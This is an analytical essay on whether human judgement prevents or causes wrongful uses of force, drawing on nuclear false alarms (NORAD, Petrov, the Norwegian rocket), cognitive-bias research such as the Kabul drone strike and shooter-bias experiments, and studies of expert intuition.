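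The documents establish that American forces harassed a nuclear-armed submarine without knowing what it carried. Savitsky probably called for the torpedo, according to several crew members, and it is fairly likely that Arkhipov helped to calm him. When the story came out at a conference in Havana in 2002, Thomas Blanton, the National Security Archive's director, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", which he called a sound bite (Lawrence Journal-World, *Papers*). His claim goes further than the testimony. Savitsky might have changed his mind without Arkhipov, and nobody knows how Washington would have responded to the loss of a ship.

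### The NORAD alert of November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, combines data from satellites and radars and passes warnings to other headquarters. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president on board.

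Officers then compared the display with the sensors that should have been feeding it. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected an attack, so the officers cancelled the alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which made people sceptical from the start. Bayes' rule supports their scepticism, because a warning is more likely to be false when an attack is unlikely to begin with.

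Most accounts of the 1979 NORAD false alarm blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was running during a test of NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

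A famous story about this alert probably describes a different one. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone at 3 a.m. that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive dated these calls to November 1979, but a press report from the time, NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), says the November alert came in the morning and that nobody notified top officials. Kimball (2019) dates the calls to 3 June 1980, when an alarm did begin in the middle of the night. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, so the details are somewhat doubtful whichever date is right.

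### The chip alerts of June 1980

NORAD's computer constantly sent the other command posts messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally zero, so that the posts could tell the lines were working. In 1980 a faulty chip worth 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May, screens at two command posts showed thousands of missiles for a few seconds, and nobody raised an alarm.

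The fault returned on 3 June. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces, reconstructs that night from declassified papers in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The papers disagree on some points, but the sequence was roughly this (Eastern time):

- 02:25: SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. By one account SAC telephones NORAD, which has detected nothing.
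- 02:27: SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- 02:28: NORAD gives the all-clear. The crews soon shut down their engines but stay on board.
- 02:31: SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- 02:37: The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles. Two minutes later the duty officer there opens a conference call between the command posts. A display then shows 220 missiles that have already landed.
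- 02:49: The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in more senior commanders.
- 02:51: The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- 02:58: SAC ends its alert, 33 minutes after the first false reading.

According to a Senate investigation, every command post had already concluded that the data were false before the duty officer escalated the call at 02:49. The investigators thought the officer did this to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous and sees no reasonable explanation for the escalation.

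NORAD then put its computers back into the faulty configuration to reproduce the error, and on 6 June the false missiles reappeared. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although it had learned three days earlier that the system could produce false missile counts. The other command posts ended their conference within four minutes, but SAC took another 13 minutes to stand down. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that evening, noted that this time the alarm had not led to a Threat Assessment Conference.

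Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that another malfunction might cause a false alert, but assured him that because people read the data, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Podvig concludes nearly the opposite, that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Officers with direct access to satellite and radar data still took a screen of random numbers seriously, and their checklists had no step for questioning the computer.

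Both men have a point. The officers got the most important judgement right on both days, and nobody came close to ordering a launch. But these alarms were easy to recognise as false, since few real attacks would jump from two missiles to 200 in 18 seconds, or land without anyone noticing. The officers' success is weak evidence of how they would have handled a plausible display during a crisis.

### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

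Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The satellite system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile and then four more. Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false. Investigators later concluded that a satellite's sensors had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

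In interviews from the 1990s onwards, Petrov gave three main reasons: he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew that Oko was new and did not trust it, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

Petrov's reasons were not equally strong. Ground radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, many minutes after launch, so the blank radar screens were weak evidence at first and stronger evidence later. He was right to distrust Oko, but he would have had the same reason to distrust a true warning. The small number of missiles was his best evidence, and it was a lucky feature of this fault. The 1979 error at NORAD displayed the kind of massive attack that Petrov expected at the start of a real war, so an officer there who reasoned as he did would have had grounds to believe the warning.

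Petrov spoke of a gut feeling, and told the BBC in 2013 that he put the odds at about even and had never been sure the alarm was false. He thought his colleagues, who unlike him had a purely military education, might have reported an attack. If he was right about them, the outcome depended partly on who was on duty.

UPI (2019) calls the Petrov incident "perhaps the most famous of all the near misses", and people have embellished it in retelling. In some versions, Petrov refuses to press a launch button, though he never had one. Most public knowledge of that night comes from Petrov and from a Soviet general who disclosed the incident in the 1990s.

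If Petrov had reported a real attack, the warning would have gone through the military command to Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, who would have had perhaps ten minutes to respond. Andropov was seriously ill. Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the leadership already feared a surprise attack. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied both countries' command systems, believed that the Soviet system was primed at the time to retaliate very quickly.

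The Russian government has denied that the world was in such danger. Its mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that a decision to use nuclear weapons could not rest on data from one source, and that radars and other systems would have had to confirm the attack. Moscow has an interest in saying so, but its account of the procedure is credible, and the radars would have continued to detect no missiles. If Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would have been in much the same position as the NORAD officers of 1979, but with less time and in a worse political climate. His report would have raised the chance of a launch, though nobody can say by how much.

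### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody passed the notice on to the radar crews, who detected a fast-climbing object that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Petrov's reason for disbelieving a small attack would have been less reassuring here, because a single nuclear explosion high above Russia could have blinded its radars before a larger attack.

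The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase let him communicate with his commanders, and he could have used it to authorise a launch. After tracking the rocket for several minutes, the radar crews could tell it was not heading for Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen as planned.

In this case the equipment correctly detected a real rocket, and the danger arose because an office had failed to forward a letter. Analysts disagree about how serious the incident was. Some regard it as the only time a nuclear power's leader has opened his nuclear briefcase in response to a possible attack. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms-control negotiator, argued in 1997 that the command system had worked as intended, and others suspect Yeltsin of dramatising the event while his war in Chechnya was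 going badly. No public evidence shows that he considered launching.

### What a clean record can prove

None of these events led to nuclear use, but the record is too short to show that people can be relied on to prevent it. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2014), a report from the British research institute Chatham House, lists 13 cases between 1962 and 2002. Four are from the Cuban missile crisis and its immediate aftermath. The others are the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980, Petrov's alarm and the Able Archer exercise in 1983, the Moscow coup attempt of 1991, the Norwegian rocket, and two confrontations between India and Pakistan.

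Suppose that the 13 cases were independent and that each had the same chance, *q*, of ending in nuclear use. The probability that all 13 would end well is (1 − *q*)^13:

| Chance of nuclear use per case | Probability of 13 good outcomes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 88% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 20.6% | 5% |

With 13 cases and no nuclear use, the conventional 95% upper bound on *q*, the chance that such a case ends in nuclear use, is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. Any higher value would have produced so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The true figure may be far lower, but 13 cases are too few to rule out a chance of roughly one in five. Lowering the bound to 1% would require about 300 cases without nuclear use.

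Counting less alarming events would give a larger sample. Podvig reports that American command posts held more than 3,000 missile conferences in 1979 and 1980, most of them over events that posed no threat to North America. If each counts as a case, the upper bound falls to about 0.1%. But a 0.1% chance in each of 3,000 cases would still mean about three expected launches in two years, so the larger sample is no more reassuring about the period as a whole. It also combines rocket tests that caused no concern with alarms that sent crews to their bombers.

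The 21% figure depends on the cases being independent, and they were not. The events of October 1962 involved the same leaders, orders and fears. The 1979 and 1980 alarms both involved NORAD and its procedures. Able Archer came six weeks after Petrov's alarm, and Soviet leaders feared a US nuclear attack during both. If each of these groups counts as one case, and the two confrontations between India and Pakistan count as another, seven cases remain and the upper bound rises to about 35%. *q* probably also changed over time. NORAD changed its message format after June 1980, and the chance that a false alarm would lead to war was presumably lower in 1995 than in 1983.

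Selection also weakens the record, because a close call is by definition an event that did not end in disaster. A list of close calls will therefore contain no disasters, however dangerous such events are. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the list omits no failures, and this is some evidence that the risk was small. But if an alarm in 1983 had led to a full nuclear exchange, there might be no historians to record it. People who can study the question will usually find that their own past went well, whether the risk was small or they were lucky. This applies less to smaller disasters. A single nuclear torpedo fired in the Sargasso Sea could have left plenty of witnesses, so the absence of any such event is stronger evidence than the absence of a world war.

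The well-known cases are also unrepresentative of the alarms that occurred. In June 1978 the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference over what turned out to be a computer mistake in a radar system, and ended it after seven minutes. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, recorded it in a short memo (Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*). On 3 October 1979 an early-warning system reported a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon, and Odom wrote that he had wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) brought that alarm to public attention 42 years later. Another conference, in March 1980, concerned launches from the Kurile Islands, and one missile's possible path crossed Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile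 Warning*). Few people have heard of these events. Stories about a lone officer who defies a machine spread more widely than stories about someone who resolves an alarm by phoning a radar station, so anyone who knows only the famous cases will overestimate how often safety has depended on individual courage.

### Which premises the cases support

This history supports the argument from human judgement most. It strongly supports the first premise, that machines and rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. Engineers did not expect a test simulation to reach the live display, a circuit check to look like an attack, or clouds to look like missile exhaust. It also supports the second premise, that humans sometimes notice the failure and refrain from acting on it. Petrov did so, even if he was half guessing, and so did the NORAD officers, whose case is better documented. Arkhipov may be another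 example, but he would have been restraining an angry captain, so the B-59 incident illustrates one person correcting another and provides little evidence about machines.

The cases give almost no support to the third premise, that machines cannot do the same. In 1979 and 1980 officers exposed the false alarms by comparing the display with the radars and satellites, which a fairly simple program could also do. Programmers could write Petrov's best reason as a rule that treats a handful of missiles as a probable error. But nobody had done so before that night, and the rule would have failed against a real attack by a few missiles. Arkhipov's reported insight, that a ship firing lights and explosives was trying to communicate, would be much harder to specify in advance. The cases do show that a machine wired to launch on Oko's signal alone would have started a war in 1983, but not that a machine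 that also required radar confirmation would have done so.

The fourth premise, that losing the human check would risk too much harm, is plausible for nuclear launch because of the stakes. But people can cause disasters as well as prevent them, and the cases do not establish which happens more often. Giving people full credit for the rescues would mean ignoring how Savitsky's temper, the American depth charges and the undelivered Norwegian notice added to the danger.

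These cases give less support to the argument from human error. Its first premise is that humans err *often*, and although the cases contain many errors, including SAC's second scramble on 6 June, a handful of famous incidents cannot establish a rate. Its third premise, that machines make fewer wrongful attacks, has even less support here, since equipment or software produced the false warnings of attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Those old warning systems do not show what a modern one could do. They also never had to identify a gunman in a street, so neither side can apply the results to battlefield targeting without further evidence.

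## Cognitive biases in decisions about force

The nuclear close calls are too few to show how often people misjudge a threat. Psychologists can count errors by giving many people the same problem with a known right answer, and much of the evidence that soldiers and leaders decide badly comes from such experiments. According to Heller, researchers have identified more than 95 cognitive biases, but that number does not show how often any one of them leads to a wrongful attack.

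### Why leaders may choose force too readily

Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon compiled a list of biases for *Why Hawks Win* (2007) and concluded that all of them favour hawks (advisers who recommend force) over doves (advisers who recommend concessions).

Overconfidence, the simplest of these biases, means being surer of one's judgements than their accuracy warrants. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, explains that leaders have little chance to correct it because nuclear crises are so rare. Weather forecasters, by contrast, predict rain well because they make many forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. She worked on an experiment with simulated wargames in which the more overconfident players were more likely to attack, especially if they were men. The researchers measured the players' confidence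 but did not manipulate it, so an aggressive temperament could have caused both the overconfidence and the attacks. McDermott also cites Jeffrey Friedman, who found overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials.

The planning fallacy is related to overconfidence. People underestimate how long their own projects will take because they focus on the plan and forget how long similar projects took, though they do not make this mistake about other people's projects. McDermott's example is Vladimir Putin, who expected to defeat Ukraine within three days. But an example chosen because the plan failed can't show how common the error is. Many German generals doubted in 1940 that they could beat France quickly, but they did so in six weeks.

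Leaders also read hostile intent into an opponent's acts. People tend to explain their own bad behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that governments see their opponents as more centralised and deliberate than they are. Leaders who make this mistake overestimate the chance that an opponent is planning an attack and underestimate how often accidents produce the same evidence. On 27 October 1962, for example, an American U-2 pilot collecting air samples near the North Pole lost his way and flew into Soviet airspace. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

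The opposite mistake is to assume that one's own peaceful intentions are obvious. Kahneman and Renshon describe American officials in 1950 who could not believe that China felt threatened as United Nations forces advanced towards its border with Korea. China entered the war soon afterwards.

People also take risks to avoid a certain loss. Kahneman and Renshon describe a choice between losing $890 for certain and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of $900, but most people prefer it. A leader who is losing a war faces a similar choice between accepting defeat and escalating in the hope of avoiding it. However, he does not know the odds, and he may have reasons to gamble that this calculation of expected loss leaves out. For example, a dictator who expects his generals to kill him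 after a defeat has little to lose personally by fighting on, even if doing so could greatly harm his country.

McDermott adds two less familiar biases. The *illusion of validity* is too much faith in a prediction because it makes a coherent story. In an experiment by Scott Plous, people rated a nuclear war that followed a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union as more likely than a nuclear war from any cause. The first cannot be more likely, because the second includes it. Under the *prominence effect*, people who have to justify a choice give priority to the value that is easiest to defend and almost no weight to others. In war that value is usually the safety of their own citizens, so leaders may give foreign civilians' lives less weight than the rule of proportionality requires.

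These biases probably do not all push in one direction. McDermott illustrates the illusion of validity with President Donald Trump, who said in December 2025 that Chinese military exercises around Taiwan did not worry him because he had a great relationship with President Xi Jinping. If he was wrong, the bias made him too relaxed. Neville Chamberlain was similarly overconfident about his personal understanding with Hitler in 1938. Kahneman and Renshon accept that hawks are sometimes right. The experiments are therefore a reason to examine arguments for war more carefully, but they do not show that leaders choose war too often.

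McDermott thinks these biases are most dangerous in personalist regimes, where one leader dominates and advisers are afraid to disagree. This is plausible, but she infers this from how such regimes work and does not compare the accuracy of dictators and elected leaders.

### Confirmation bias and the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to discount evidence against it. Jervis pointed out that interpreting new information in light of old beliefs is often reasonable. In 1979, for example, the NORAD officers doubted their screens partly because relations with Moscow were calm. Relying on old beliefs becomes an error when people give a belief more weight than it deserves, or treat a fact as support for a belief when the fact would be just as likely if the belief were false.

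Heller gives the example of the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed dozens of civilians. American forces thought the building was a Taliban base, and took its arches as confirmation because a nearby base had them too. But arches are common in the region, so they were no evidence of this.

Experiments have found similar errors among trained personnel. In one that Heller reports, operators of the Patriot air-defence system had to decide whether aircraft were hostile. When the evidence conflicted, their decisions depended on the order in which they saw it, and misleading information harmed their decisions more if it came early. In another, officers who specialised in defending ships against aircraft worked through six 18-minute scenarios. They ignored how common hostile aircraft were to begin with (the base rate) and remembered more of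 the evidence that supported their final conclusions.

The best-known recent case took place during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State (ISIS) killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans outside Kabul airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city.

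On the morning of 29 August, drone crews saw a white Corolla stop at a building that analysts had linked to ISIS. They followed the car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a California-based nutrition charity and was running errands and driving colleagues. In the afternoon, men loaded containers into the car. Analysts suspected explosives, but The New York Times later found that the containers had probably held water. Just before five o'clock, Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of his home, a few kilometres from the airport, and the Americans fired a missile. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Officials at first cited a second explosion as proof that the car had contained a bomb. Military leaders admitted the mistake on 17 September.

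Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reported on the strike in November and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns, and confirmation bias, since the people involved expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, although Said thought a viewer could easily miss the child. Heller says the operators also ignored the charity's presence and unexpected movements of people in the compound. The movements are the clearer example of confirmation bias, because the operators could have ignored the charity only if they knew it was there.

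A calculation shows how the analysts could find supporting evidence at every stage and still be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomber was driving one of 1,000 white Corollas in Kabul, so that each had a 0.1% chance of being his. If the bomber's car was 100 times as likely as any other to stop at the suspect building, the stop raised the chance to about 9%. If a bomber was three times as likely as an innocent driver to load heavy containers, the loading raised it to about 23%. Each observation made an attack more likely, but the driver was still probably innocent. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had warned of this kind of mistake in 2005. In its imaginary example, most cars in an area are white Jeeps with black roofs, and a commander attacks one because it matches an intelligence report, without checking how common such cars are.

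Said knew the outcome of the strike when he diagnosed confirmation bias, and that could have affected his judgement too. If the car had contained a bomb, the same inferences might have looked like good intelligence work. But the child in the video and the innocent explanations for the containers could have been considered before the launch, so the error is not entirely a product of hindsight.

The case supports the first premise of the argument from human error and shows that people can err badly even with hours to decide. It gives less support to the premise that machines would make fewer wrongful attacks. Software that searched the video for people might have noticed the child, but software that matched cars to an intelligence profile might have picked out Ahmadi's car, as the analysts did.

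### Stereotypes and the decision to shoot

A soldier at close range has less information and much less time than the Kabul analysts, so memory and stereotypes may have more influence. Availability bias is judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. Heller thinks a soldier who has survived an ambush by a man in civilian robes will be quicker to suspect other men in robes. He also expects a lieutenant who has seen roadside bombs explode to predict more of them than one who has only read about them. Heller offers no measurement of this effect in combat, and the lieutenant may have learned something true about his district. His estimate would be biased only if he gave his own memories too much weight compared with other patrols' reports.

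The evidence on stereotypes is much more detailed. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues described a simple video game in which a man suddenly appears in a scene such as a park or train station, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a wallet or phone. The player has to press "shoot" if he is armed and "don't shoot" if he is not. Half the men are Black and half are white, and half of each group carry guns.

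In the first experiment, 40 students had 850 milliseconds to respond. They made few errors, but they shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds faster than armed white men, and took about 11 milliseconds longer to clear unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. In the second, 44 students had only 630 milliseconds, and the bias appeared in their errors:

| Average errors per 20 men of each kind | White | Black |
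|---|---|---|
| Unarmed men shot | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| Armed men not shot | 2.46 | 1.48 |

The students could tell guns from other objects equally well whatever the man's race (d′ was 2.47 for white men and 2.48 for Black men), but they needed less evidence before shooting a Black man. Two further experiments suggested that personal hostility was not the main cause. Players who thought American culture portrays Black people as violent showed more bias, but players with more prejudiced attitudes did not. Black and white adults recruited at bus stations, shopping malls and food courts in Denver showed about the same bias.

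Heller wrongly calls the participants in this research police officers. They were students and members of the public. He also overstates the bias when he says that they mistakenly shot Black suspects "far more often" than white ones. The difference in the second experiment was less than one man in 20, and it was statistically significant only when the researchers left out six images that had confused many participants. He is right that the bias affected the threshold for shooting and not the ability to recognise a gun.

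The game's scoring also favored shooting. Players gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, but lost 40 for sparing an armed man and 20 for shooting an unarmed one. Shooting therefore gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of a gun is above one in three. Since half the men had guns, a player who had no idea what a man was holding would have scored better on average by shooting. This helps to explain why players shot unarmed men, but not why they treated the races differently, because Black and white men were equally likely to be armed.

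The researchers tested police in a later study. *Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared 237 officers, 124 from Denver and 113 from 14 states, with 127 Denver civilians. All three groups showed a similar racial bias in how quickly they responded. The civilians again had a lower threshold for shooting Black men, but this bias was weak in the Denver officers, and the officers from elsewhere did not show it. A second experiment with 31 officers and 45 civilians found much the same difference. The evidence that the officers were less biased than the civilians was statistically borderline in both experiments. Even so, the results contradict Heller's use of the 2002 study as evidence about police. An officer who takes slightly longer to recognise a phone in a Black man's hand but does not shoot has not made the error that Heller describes.

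As a military example, Heller cites an experiment in which Fleming, Bandy and Kimble (2010) showed American cadets a face, then a man holding a gun or a common object such as a drill, and asked them to decide quickly whether to shoot. The cadets wrongly chose to shoot more often after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing. Heller calls this a replication of the finding about Black men, but he reports no such result for Black faces, and the effect seems to have depended on the clothes. He doesn't say how large the effect was. In another experiment he cites, students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to think that someone else had a gun.

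### Time pressure and sleep loss

Correll and colleagues' game also provides evidence about time pressure. In the 2007 experiments, participants got 4.7% of trials wrong when they had 850 milliseconds and 16% wrong when they had 630. They also failed to respond in time on 4.8% and 17% of trials. Different people took part in each version, so the comparison is only approximate. The error rates in this table follow from each group's average sensitivity and threshold, leaving out the trials on which people ran out of time:

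| Group | Time limit | Sensitivity (d′) | Unarmed men shot | Armed men missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 850 ms | 3.5 | 4% | 4% |
| Civilians | 850 ms | 3.2 | 6% | 5% |
| Police | 630 ms | 2.3 | 15% | 11% |
| Civilians | 630 ms | 1.4 | 32% | 17% |

With less time, both groups became much worse at telling armed men from unarmed ones. They also became more willing to shoot, which made shooting unarmed men the more common error. A soldier who turns a corner and meets a stranger may have about this long to decide. A drone crew has more time, as does a president with several minutes to respond to a warning. Short deadlines may harm their decisions too, but these experiments cannot show by how much.

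In one of the sleep-loss studies that Heller summarises, performance on a task combining decisions and short-term memory fell by 25% for each day without sleep. Deployed soldiers average about five and a half to six and a half hours of sleep a night, so the figure applies to the hardest periods of a campaign, not a normal week.

In another study, 59% of Norwegian cadets who had barely slept were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Heller gives no figure for rested cadets, so it is impossible to tell how much of this willingness was due to exhaustion rather than ordinary obedience.

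Other researchers put experienced American Rangers and Navy SEALs through simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather, hard physical work and verbal abuse. Their vigilance, reaction time, reasoning and memory all deteriorated more than they would have from getting drunk. These combined stresses are closer to real fighting than sleep loss alone, but their effects can't be separated. Mental fatigue seems to impair decisions even after short periods of effort. In one study, soldiers who had spent 49 minutes on a demanding mental task were 16% more likely to shoot at the wrong target.

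The evidence on exhaustion supports the argument from human error better than most research on particular biases does, because machines do not need sleep. But armies can also rest soldiers or relieve them sooner, so a fair comparison would compare the machine with a rested soldier wherever the army could have provided one.

### How far the results apply to war

No experiment can recreate the danger of combat. A soldier who is afraid to die may take more care than a student playing for $20, or may panic and take less. Also, in Correll and colleagues' game, half the people were armed and every armed person was a threat, while on many patrols nearly everyone a soldier meets is a civilian. Researchers therefore cannot use the game's error rates to estimate how often soldiers shoot civilians.

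Some psychological findings have also failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated 13 experiments with 36 groups of participants. It strongly confirmed anchoring, the tendency for a first number or impression to influence later estimates. It found no evidence that brief exposure to a flag or to images of money changes people's political or economic attitudes. The racial bias in shooting speed has held up well across many experiments, and the researchers' own summary, the University of Colorado's *Police Officer's Dilemma* page, calls their evidence "robust". The bias in errors is less consistent, as the police results show.

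Some biases may be useful in dangerous places. McDermott argues that natural selection favoured habits that helped our ancestors survive, even if those habits caused some mistakes. It was safer to waste a little energy fleeing from a harmless rustle in the grass than to risk ignoring a lion. A habit of seeing threats may also keep a soldier alive, but his false alarms harm civilians, as at the checkpoints in Afghanistan. McDermott thinks that nuclear weapons have made some of these habits disastrous, because a false alarm could now kill more people than any threat our ancestors failed to notice.

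Most experiments on cognitive biases test students and members of the public, who may be less rational than leaders. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists had exaggerated how differently the two groups make decisions. Much of the disagreement between elites and citizens about foreign policy came from differences in the groups' makeup, such as education and sex, rather than from expertise.

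Kertzer's comparison makes it hard to dismiss an experiment merely because ordinary people took part. However, officials answering a survey do not have advisers or responsibility for a war, so the results do not establish how a head of government would behave in a crisis. The police experiments also show that a trained group can differ from the public on the task it trains for.

### Are 95% of decisions intuitive?

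Heller tries to generalise from individual biases to human decisions as a whole. He writes that cognitive psychologists believe people make "almost 95%" of their decisions by fast, intuitive thinking, and that the figure is probably higher for soldiers in combat. He cites a 2013 paper by Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede about errors in medical diagnosis. In a 1999 book, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson give a similar number as a rule of thumb for the share of thought that is unconscious.

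It is hard to see how anyone could have measured this figure. A researcher would first have to decide what counts as one decision, and whether each small movement a driver makes of the steering wheel qualifies. Even if the figure were right for daily life as a whole, it would include trivial choices such as what to wear, so no one could infer from it what share of air strikes armies choose by intuition.

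Intuitive decisions are not necessarily bad either. McDermott, who worries a great deal about leaders' biases, says fast thinking works quite well most of the time. Slow decisions can also go wrong, as the Kabul strike shows. The argument from human error requires an estimate of how often people attack the wrong target, and the 95% figure would not provide one even if it were accurate.

Heller and McDermott draw on much of the same psychology but disagree about machines. Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do, partly because they will not share soldiers' biases. McDermott argues that handing nuclear decisions to AI would not help, because AI learns from human decisions and would repeat human errors on a larger scale. Each could be right about a different kind of machine. Engineers could give a weapon the same firing threshold for every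 target regardless of race or dress, which would avoid the bias that Correll and colleagues found among students. But a weapon that learned whom to shoot from records of past shootings could learn that bias too.

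## Whether expertise, training and procedure correct the errors

The second premise of the argument from human error is that training cannot remove enough of the error. Most bias experiments test people on unfamiliar problems, but psychologists who study experienced professionals at work have a higher opinion of human judgement.

### How experienced commanders decide

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein began studying fire commanders for the US Army, which wanted to know how people make good decisions in very little time. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 firefighters who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each described a difficult fire, and the interviewers then asked about the options at each point where the commander could have acted differently, 156 points in all. They had expected commanders to compare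 at least two options, but found evidence of this in fewer than 12% of cases. In over 80%, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works in it.

Klein called this *recognition-primed decision-making*. It has four steps:

1. The commander recognises the type of situation. This tells him which cues matter, what he can hope to achieve, what should happen next and how people usually respond.
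2. If something contradicts his expectations, he looks again and tries to think of a story that explains all the facts.
3. He takes the usual response and imagines carrying it out in this particular place.
4. If he sees no problem, he acts. If he sees one, he changes the plan, or moves on to the next most typical response if he can't fix it.

For example, a platoon leader under fire from a tree line might think of sending a squad round to the left, picture it crossing an open field, and send it to the right instead. He has considered two plans without comparing them.

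*Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) reports much the same pattern in real air-defence incidents on US Navy Aegis cruisers, where officers compared options less than 5% of the time.

These studies describe how experts decide, but do not measure how often they are right. The fire commanders were also reconstructing their thoughts from memory, and they rarely felt that they had chosen between options, so the interviewers had to infer the alternatives. Klein describes a better test of decision quality, in which sixteen skilled chess players looked at four positions and named the first move that came to mind. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves acceptable, about one in six, but 41 of the players' 64 first choices were acceptable, or nearly two-thirds. Experience helped, but more than a third of the first choices were still poor, and chess players have time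 to reconsider a move, which soldiers in combat may not.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman began as a sceptic about expert judgement. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he continued to feel certain of them.

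Kahneman and Klein spent several years examining their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they hold that a professional's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The person's confidence is a poor guide, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgement can feel the same.

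A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give warfare and poker as examples, since good moves in either improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. They also warn that professionals are often skilled at one part of a job and not at another, and cite a review that found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. A drone strike requires skill both at recognizing what is in the images and at judging what it means. The Americans who followed Zemari Ahmadi through Kabul correctly saw a white Corolla and men loading containers, but were wrong about what the men were doing.

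Only some of an infantry patrol's work meets the two conditions. A soldier who chooses bad cover finds out quickly, and instructors can repeat the exercise until he chooses better. He gets much worse feedback on whether strangers are hostile. If he lets a man pass, he may never learn who the man was. If he shoots the man, the unit may record the dead man as an insurgent whoever he was, and the soldier will then trust the cue he acted on more, even if it means nothing. Kahneman and Klein give a medical example of such misleading feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

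Air-defence crews are better placed because they can practise on simulators, where an instructor knows what every object on the screen is and can tell them at once. However, crews learn only the cues that the simulator's designers thought of. Exercises also tend to contain far more attacks than ordinary patrols do, so a crew may learn to expect an attack when an airliner is much more likely.

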